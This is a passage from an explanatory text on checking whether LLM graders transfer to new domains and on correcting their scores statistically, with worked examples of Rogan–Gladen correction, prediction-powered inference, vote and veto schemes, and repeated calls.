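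With the same model and transcripts, asking the graders about skills from the experts' own rating instruments gave a correlation of 0.42, while asking about general qualities such as clarity and engagement gave 0.32. The two sets of questions also differed in number and prompt length, so their content may not explain the whole difference. Copying the instruments' descriptions of each score level into the prompt added almost nothing to the correlation.

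The counselling correlation of 0.52 is close to the legal grader's rank correlation of 0.49 on model-written solutions, so these results conflict less with the legal study than they seem to. The legal result looks like a failure because the grader had reached 0.76 on human-written work, while the counselling result looks like a success because training in the same domain did no better. The counselling ratings came from one expert each, which also limits how high the correlation could be. The counselling domains were also fairly similar, since all three collections came from one university and their rating instruments covered overlapping skills.

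The grader's ranking of conversations transferred to the new domain, but its scores did not. Conversations that the experts rated 2 received an average prediction of 3.28, and those rated 5 received 3.94. With a pass mark of 3, a typical weak conversation would pass. Hallmen and André therefore recommend using the predictions to decide which conversations to review first.

Their data also had a fault that a team could easily mistake for poor transfer. A microphone failure put both speakers in the vaccination consultations on one track, and the software attributed 16% of the segments to the wrong person. Correcting these errors raised the correlation for that collection from 0.40 to 0.49 without any change to the graders.

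### A transfer check

A team can check a grader in a new domain in seven steps:

1. List what has changed since validation, including the criterion and the software, and decide the lowest acceptable TPR and TNR before looking at any results.
2. Collect real outputs from the new domain and have two people with the relevant expertise label them without seeing the grader's verdicts. Keep roughly equal numbers of positive and negative cases, chosen by the human label. Fifty of each will reveal a large change.
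3. Run the grader on these cases and on the original validation set, using the same model version and settings for both.
4. Calculate the TPR and TNR with their intervals in each domain, then for each target, language, topic and type of error.
5. Run the polarity probe and repeat the original question on a sample from both domains.
6. Count refusals, blocked responses and unreadable answers separately, for positive and negative cases in each subgroup.
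7. Have the new annotators label some of the original cases, mixed in with the new ones, to see whether they apply the same standard as the original annotators.

Rerunning the grader on the original set shows whether lower rates come from the new domain or from a change in the grader. If the provider has updated the model, the rates may have fallen in both domains.

*An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) includes a small check of its grader against human annotators in two domains, engineering and cooking. The models in the study learned from human preferences in one domain and answered questions in the other. Three annotators judged 60 items in each domain. The grader agreed with them 62% to 80% of the time, and they agreed with one another 69% to 77% of the time. This check would have exposed a complete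 failure in either domain, but it was too small to measure agreement precisely, since 62% agreement on 60 items has a 95% interval of about 49% to 73%. It also didn't cover the study's summarisation task, where the shift from informal Reddit posts to news articles was wider.

### Reading the pattern

Each pattern has a likely cause and at least one rival explanation:

| Result in the new domain | Likely cause | Rival explanation | How to tell them apart |
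|---|---|---|---|
| TPR and TNR move in opposite directions | Shifted threshold | The new annotators are stricter or more lenient | Compare their labels on the original cases |
| TPR and TNR both fall | Lost discrimination | Faulty human labels | Ask another expert to relabel a random sample |
| Errors cluster in one category | Rubric mismatch or missing knowledge | Chance, or one annotator's mistakes | Label fresh cases from that category |
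| More refusals | Policy trigger | Formatting failures, or a new model version | Read the status flags and rerun the original set |
| More contradictions under reversed questions | Trouble with negation in the new wording or language | More borderline cases | Compare with repeats of the original question |
| Lower repeat agreement | More borderline cases | Different software or settings | Rerun the original set in the same setup |

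Invented figures show how the first two patterns look. The last two columns give discrimination (d') and the threshold (c), where a more negative c means a more lenient grader:

| | TPR | TNR | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original domain | 90% | 80% | 2.12 | −0.22 |
| Legal questions | 96% | 60% | 2.00 | −0.75 |
| Medical questions | 76% | 66% | 1.12 | −0.15 |
| Tax questions | 90% | 60% | 1.53 | −0.51 |

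On legal questions the grader has become more lenient but discriminates almost as well as before, so the team could try a higher pass mark or a stricter prompt and then test it on new cases. On medical questions the grader has lost about half of its discrimination, and changing the pass mark won't restore it. Grading those questions requires a reference answer, a better model or human graders. On tax questions only the TNR has fallen, which reflects both some added leniency and some lost discrimination.

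The medical result could also come entirely from bad labels. Suppose the grader still has a true TPR of 90% and TNR of 80%, but a fifth of the labels in each class are wrong, and these label errors are unrelated to the grader's own errors. The cases labelled positive are then 80% truly positive and 20% truly negative, so the grader accepts 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 20% = 76% of them. It rejects 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 10% = 66% of the cases labelled negative. Both figures match the table.

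Labelling errors can be systematic. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *A Judge Should Know What Changed* that programs that use only surface form could reproduce 55% to 67% of the labels in five public datasets, including 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench. The labels may still be right, because better answers may also differ in form. But if annotators in a new domain reward polish, a grader that also rewards polish will look accurate, and one that judges the content will look worse than it is.

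Stricter annotators could also explain the legal result. They would label some borderline outputs negative that the original annotators would have labelled positive. The grader accepts many of these, so its TNR would fall. The outputs still labelled positive would be the clearest ones, so its TPR would rise. The remedy depends on which annotators' standard is right for the new domain. If the stricter labels are correct, the grader needs a higher threshold there.

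A cluster of errors in one category needs particular caution because a team that checks many categories will usually find one that looks bad by chance. Suppose a grader has a true TNR of 80% in every category and the team tests ten categories with ten negative cases each. There is a 72% chance that at least one category shows a TNR of 60% or lower. If the errors persist in fresh cases, the team can add the missing fact to the grader's prompt to test for a lack of knowledge, and clarify the criterion without adding facts to test for a rubric mismatch.

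A rise in refusals can distort the other patterns. If the grader now refuses to grade the most harmful outputs, the remaining negative cases may be milder and harder to recognise, so the TNR may fall even though the grader's judgment hasn't changed. The team should compare the rates on kinds of cases that the grader answers in both domains.

A grader's true negative rate (TNR) can fall in a new domain even if the measured rate doesn't change. If the grader rejects 40 of 50 negative cases in both domains, the measured difference is zero, but its 95% margin of error is about 16 points either way, so the TNR could have fallen by almost that much. A more useful test is whether the whole 95% interval for the new domain is above the minimum TNR that the team set in advance. For 40 of 50, that interval runs from 67% to 89%, so the grader passes if the minimum is 65% but not if it is 75%.

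## Can a biased grader's scores be corrected?

If a team knows how often a grader accepts good and bad outputs, it can estimate the true share of good outputs from the grader's pass rate. This corrects the score for a whole set of outputs, not the individual verdicts, and it fails if the grader's error rates have changed since the team measured them. Even when the correction works, the margin of error can be so wide that the team would do better to use its human labels alone.

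### Solving for the true share

With g for the true share of positive cases and p for the share of outputs that the grader accepts, the earlier equation for the pass rate is

p = g · TPR + (1 − g) · (1 − TNR)

Solving for g gives

g = (p + TNR − 1) / (TPR + TNR − 1)

J is the denominator of this formula, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* applies the formula to graders.

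The lenient grader from the worked example accepts 94.4% of outputs, with a TPR of 96% and a TNR of 25%. The formula gives a corrected rate of (0.944 + 0.25 − 1) / 0.21 = 92.4%, which matches the true rate of 92.5% apart from rounding.

The correction is only two percentage points at this prevalence. The raw pass rate is too high when g, the true share of valid outputs, is below (1 − TNR) / (2 − TPR − TNR), and too low when g is above it. For the lenient grader, this threshold is about 95%. If only 60% of outputs were valid and the error rates stayed the same, the grader would still accept 87.6% of outputs, and the formula would correct this to 60%.

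### What the correction costs in precision

Dividing by a J of 0.21 multiplies any error in p by 4.8. With 1,000 graded outputs, the lenient grader's pass rate has a 95% margin of error of about 1.4 points, which becomes 6.8 points after correction. That assumes the TPR and TNR are known exactly. In practice they come from a labelled calibration sample, and the variance of the corrected share is approximately

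[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − g)² · TNR(1 − TNR)/m₀ + g² · TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁] / J²

Here n is the number of graded outputs, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of negative and positive cases in the calibration sample. To build a 95% interval, the paper adds one success and one failure to the counts used to estimate the TPR and the TNR, and about two of each to the counts used to estimate p. It also shifts the centre slightly and cuts the interval off at 0 and 1. These adjustments make the interval more reliable in small samples.

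Suppose a team estimates the grader's error rates from the 925 valid and 75 invalid outputs in the worked example, and the grader then accepts 944 of 1,000 new outputs. After correction, the interval for the true share of valid outputs runs from 83% to 100%. The human labels on the original 1,000 outputs alone give 92.5%, plus or minus 1.6 points. If the new outputs resemble the old ones, those labels give a much more precise estimate than the corrected score. Even with unlimited new verdicts from the grader, the corrected score would have a margin of about 6.6 points.

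A better grader can beat human labels alone, but only if it is very accurate. If TPR and TNR are equal, both must exceed about 85%, and even at 90% the correction helps only when the true share is between 17% and 83%. None of the seven graders tested in the paper met these requirements on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two anonymous models' responses. GPT-4.1-mini did meet them on AlpacaEval, another benchmark of chat responses. Noisy human votes may partly explain the Chatbot Arena result.

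The correction reduced bias on Chatbot Arena. The researchers used GPT-4.1-mini to estimate six models' win rates, with a random 10% of the comparisons as the calibration sample. Over 100 random splits, the average error moved closer to zero for all six models. The intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 points wide on average.

A team that can choose how many labelled cases of each kind to collect can narrow the interval. The paper recommends a pilot of about ten positive and ten negative cases to get rough error rates, then dividing the whole labelling budget in the ratio

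m₀ / m₁ ≈ (1/p − 1) · √((1 − TNR) / (1 − TPR))

For the lenient grader and 200 labels, this rule gives 41 negative and 159 positive cases. It assumes that both rates are close to 100%, but this grader's TNR is only 25%. Minimising the variance formula directly gives 30 negative and 170 positive cases. Both splits suit estimating the pass rate when most outputs are valid, but they leave few negative cases for measuring the TNR.

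The paper also gives an example in which about 200 labels narrow the interval to less than 10 points. The grader in that example accepts 30% of outputs and has a TNR of 70%, so the corrected share is zero and the interval can't extend below zero. If half of the outputs were correct, the same grader and 200 evenly divided labels would give an interval about 18 points wide.

### When the old error rates no longer apply

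Suppose the lenient grader moves to a new domain where only 60% of outputs are valid. The TPR is still 96%, but the TNR has risen from 25% to 35%. The grader accepts 0.6 × 96% + 0.4 × 65% = 83.6% of outputs. With the old error rates, the formula estimates the valid share as (0.836 + 0.25 − 1) / 0.21, or 41%, instead of 60%.

The raw score was 24 points too high, and the corrected one is 19 points too low. A team that trusted it would conclude that most outputs had become invalid, although the grader had actually become better at catching bad ones. The error in the corrected share is

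[g · (change in TPR) − (1 − g) · (change in TNR)] / J

where J comes from the old rates. With a J of 0.8, the same ten-point rise in TNR would have caused an error of only 5 points.

A corrected share below 0% or above 100% means that the grader's error rates have changed, unless sampling error explains it. Under the old error rates, the lenient grader would accept between 75% and 96% of any set of outputs, so a pass rate of 70% gives a corrected share of −24%. The software published with *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* replaces negative values with zero, which hides the problem, so a team should also save the original value. The 41% in the example is a possible share, so it would not reveal a change in the error rates.

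The rates can change even if the outputs stay the same. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes graders at MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools. When a vendor upgraded the model behind one grader, the pass rate for factual accuracy fell from 97% to 11% in a day, and an investigation traced the drop to the measurement.

If the grader's error rates vary with something observable, such as response length, a team can group the responses by it, correct each group separately and then average the results, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* suggests. This method needs enough labelled cases in every group. It can't correct for a shift from obvious to subtle errors, because nobody knows which unlabelled outputs contain subtle errors.

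### Combining a few labels with many verdicts

Another approach starts from a small random sample of the outputs being scored, which people label, and uses the grader only to refine the result:

g ≈ (share of the sample that people accept) + λ · (grader's pass rate on all outputs − its pass rate on the sample)

If the grader accepts more of the full set than of the sample, the sample was probably a little worse than average, so the formula raises the estimate by an amount that depends on the weight λ. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference (PPI). *Noisy but Valid* (2026) describes three versions. The original fixes λ at 1, PPI++ chooses the value that minimises the variance, and ridge PPI adds a penalty that makes this choice more stable. When λ is zero, the grader has no effect on the estimate, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* shows that setting λ to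 1/J gives the Rogan–Gladen formula.

The next table gives approximate 95% margins of error, calculated from the variance of each estimate, with 200 random human labels and unlimited grader verdicts. The better grader has a TPR and TNR of 90%, and half of the outputs it grades are positive.

| Method | Lenient grader, 92.5% positive | Better grader, 50% positive |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | ±3.7 points | ±6.9 points |
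| PPI++ | ±3.5 points | ±4.2 points |
| PPI with λ = 1 | ±4.2 points | ±4.4 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±14.7 points | ±5.2 points |

With the lenient grader, PPI++ sets λ to about 0.28, and the unlimited verdicts are worth only about 12 extra human labels, compared with about 350 for the better grader. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) also found PPI++ more efficient than the Rogan–Gladen formula for yes/no verdicts.

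PPI doesn't need stable error rates, because the labelled sample reflects how the grader behaves on the outputs being scored, but it needs fresh labels for each target and domain. If the team reuses an old sample with a different share of correct answers, PPI is biased, while the Rogan–Gladen formula is not, provided the TPR and TNR haven't changed. For example, with a TPR of 90% and a TNR of 70%, if the old sample is 75% correct and the new set is 50% correct, PPI with λ = 1 is off by 10 points.

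*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* tested the methods by comparing Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. The table shows Gemma's estimated lead in percentage points, with 95% intervals, when Mistral Large was the grader.

| Method | Mathematics (true lead +0.3) | Biology (true lead +4.8) |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
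| Rogan–Gladen, same error rates for both models | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| PPI++, separate labels | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

In biology, correcting both models' scores with the same error rates made a misleading result much worse, and the narrow interval made it look trustworthy. The grader's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, so no single pair of error rates could fit both. Using separate rates for each model avoided the misleadingly narrow interval, but the new interval was too wide to be useful. PPI++ gave the right winner but overstated that model's lead, perhaps because the labelled sample was unrepresentative. With a J this low, PPI++ relies almost entirely on that sample.

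The mathematics result is more worrying because comparing J between the two models would not have prevented it. J was 0.40 for Gemma and 0.52 for Qwen, but the interval for the difference included zero. A team could reasonably have treated the error rates as equal and then announced a lead for Qwen that didn't exist. The paper therefore recommends reporting J for each target and the difference between them, and treating a small difference as necessary but not sufficient for sharing error rates.

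### Votes, vetoes and regression

Jain and colleagues tried to correct the programming-feedback graders' leniency by combining all 14 graders. For each of the six labelled targets, they compared each method's estimate of the share of valid feedback with the share that humans judged valid.

| Method | Largest error, in points | Human labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| Worst single grader | 17.6 | None |
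| Majority vote, original data | 14.8 | None |
| Majority vote, repaired data | 4.8 | None |
| Veto by four graders, repaired data | 2.8 | Enough to choose the number four |
| Regression | 1.2 | Five fully labelled targets |

The majority rule accepted an item if at least eight graders called it valid, so a missing verdict had the same effect as a rejection. An item with ten "valid" verdicts would fail if three of them went missing. Repairing badly formatted verdicts therefore cut the largest error by two thirds. A veto requires four explicit "invalid" verdicts, so missing ones affect it less. The main text describes the veto as largely unaffected by missing verdicts, although an appendix gives an error of 4.4 points on the original data.

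Majority voting can make a shared bias worse. If each of 14 graders independently rejected 25% of invalid items, a majority would reject only about 4%, because each grader is more likely to accept an invalid item than to reject it. The graders' errors were not independent, and the majority rejected 19.2%. The veto rejected 30.9% of invalid items (TNR) and accepted 95.5% of valid ones (TPR). With independent errors, it would have rejected almost half of the invalid items.

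The veto still accepted 69% of invalid feedback, so its small error depends on invalid feedback being rare. At those error rates, its estimate of the share of valid items is unbiased only when about 94% are valid. If 60% were valid, the estimate would be 85%.

Regression applies the equation for p to every combination of grader and target at once. The 14 graders and 14 targets give 196 pass rates, which the method uses to estimate 42 unknowns: the share of valid feedback for each target, and the TPR and TNR of each grader. Without human labels, the largest error was 15.8 points, because the same pass rates can come from good targets with strict graders or from worse targets with lenient ones. Human labels for one target reduced the error to about that of the veto. Missing verdicts made little difference.

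The 1.2 and the 2.8 are not directly comparable, because the 1.2 is an average of six errors and the 2.8 is the largest of six. Calibrating on five labelled targets left only one for testing, so each "largest error" was a single error, and the 1.2 averages these over the six possible choices. The researchers also chose the regression weights by a grid search, apparently on the same data. Regression is probably more accurate, but its advantage may be smaller than it appears in the table. Regression also needs a lot of labelling, because a human must label every output from each calibration target.

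The regression assumes that each grader's TPR and TNR are the same for every target, which Jain and colleagues call a strong assumption. Based on their figures, this doesn't seem to hold exactly, at least for the combined verdicts. If the veto's rates had been the same for every target, it would have overestimated the valid share of GPT-4's feedback (86.5%) by 5.4 points, but the reported maximum was 2.8 points. A low error on these six targets therefore doesn't guarantee a low error on a new one.

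### Moving the threshold and repeating the call

Moving the pass mark or rewording the rubric can reduce response bias directly, and a better threshold also makes the corrected scores more precise. At a neutral threshold, where the lenient grader's J peaks at 0.41, the correction would multiply sampling error by 2.4 instead of 4.8.

Repeating the same call and taking the majority verdict reduces random variation but does not correct bias. If a grader accepts a particular bad output in 70% of calls, a majority vote over many calls will accept it almost every time.

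Requiring a unanimous verdict raises the threshold for flagging a failure. MagicSchool's graders flag an output only if every call returns a failure. The number of calls is set for each grader, up to five, and the software stops at the first pass. If the calls are independent, all five will flag an output only 3% of the time when a single call flags it half of the time, but 90% of the time when a single call flags it 98% of the time. Unanimity doesn't remove false alarms that recur on every call.

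Rohlfs and colleagues combined this rule with new models and more lenient rubrics for their 21 graders. Under some rubrics, graders were to pass an output if the violation was a judgment call. On 2,482 synthetic test cases, the number of flags fell from 4,002 to 88, while the number of real failures among them rose from 24 to 43. The revised graders also caught all 570 severe failures in a second synthetic set, but that set excluded borderline cases.

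The study can't show how much the repeated calls contributed, because the team made the changes together and tuned them on the same 2,482 cases. The method of checking the flags also changed. But the unanimity rule can only remove flags, so the rise in real failures from 24 to 43 must have come from something else, most likely the new models and rubrics.

### Why individual verdicts stay unreliable

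The remedies act on different errors:

| Remedy | Effect on response bias | Effect on random variation |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen formula | Removes it from the score if the error rates still apply | Magnifies it by 1/J |
| PPI++ | Removes it from the score if the labels are a random sample | Reduces it compared with human labels alone |
| New pass mark or rubric | Can reduce it in the verdicts | No reliable effect |
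| Majority of several graders | Leaves a shared bias in place or strengthens it | Reduces it |
| Veto by a few graders | Shifts verdicts toward rejection | Depends on the number required |
| Regression on several targets | Removes it from the score if the error rates are stable | Reduces it by pooling many pass rates |
| Majority of repeated calls | Leaves it in place or strengthens it | Reduces it |
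| Unanimous repeated calls | Shifts verdicts away from flagging | Removes most unstable flags |

The formula, PPI++ and regression each produce a number for the whole set. In the worked example, a team could use them to estimate that about 75 of the 1,000 outputs are invalid, but not to identify which ones. Even the outputs that the lenient grader rejects are mostly valid, so the best guess about any single output is "valid", whatever the grader's verdict. The corrected score would therefore not help a team decide which feedback to show to students.

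Changing the threshold changes individual verdicts, but it trades one kind of error for the other. Repeated calls can recover discrimination lost to random variation, but they can't improve the grader's underlying judgment. Several graders can do better than one if they notice different faults, as the slightly higher J of the veto (0.26, against 0.21 for the lenient grader) suggests. If a wrong suggestion looks right to every grader, catching it requires new information, such as an independently written solution, the results of running the code, or a review by someone who knows the subject.
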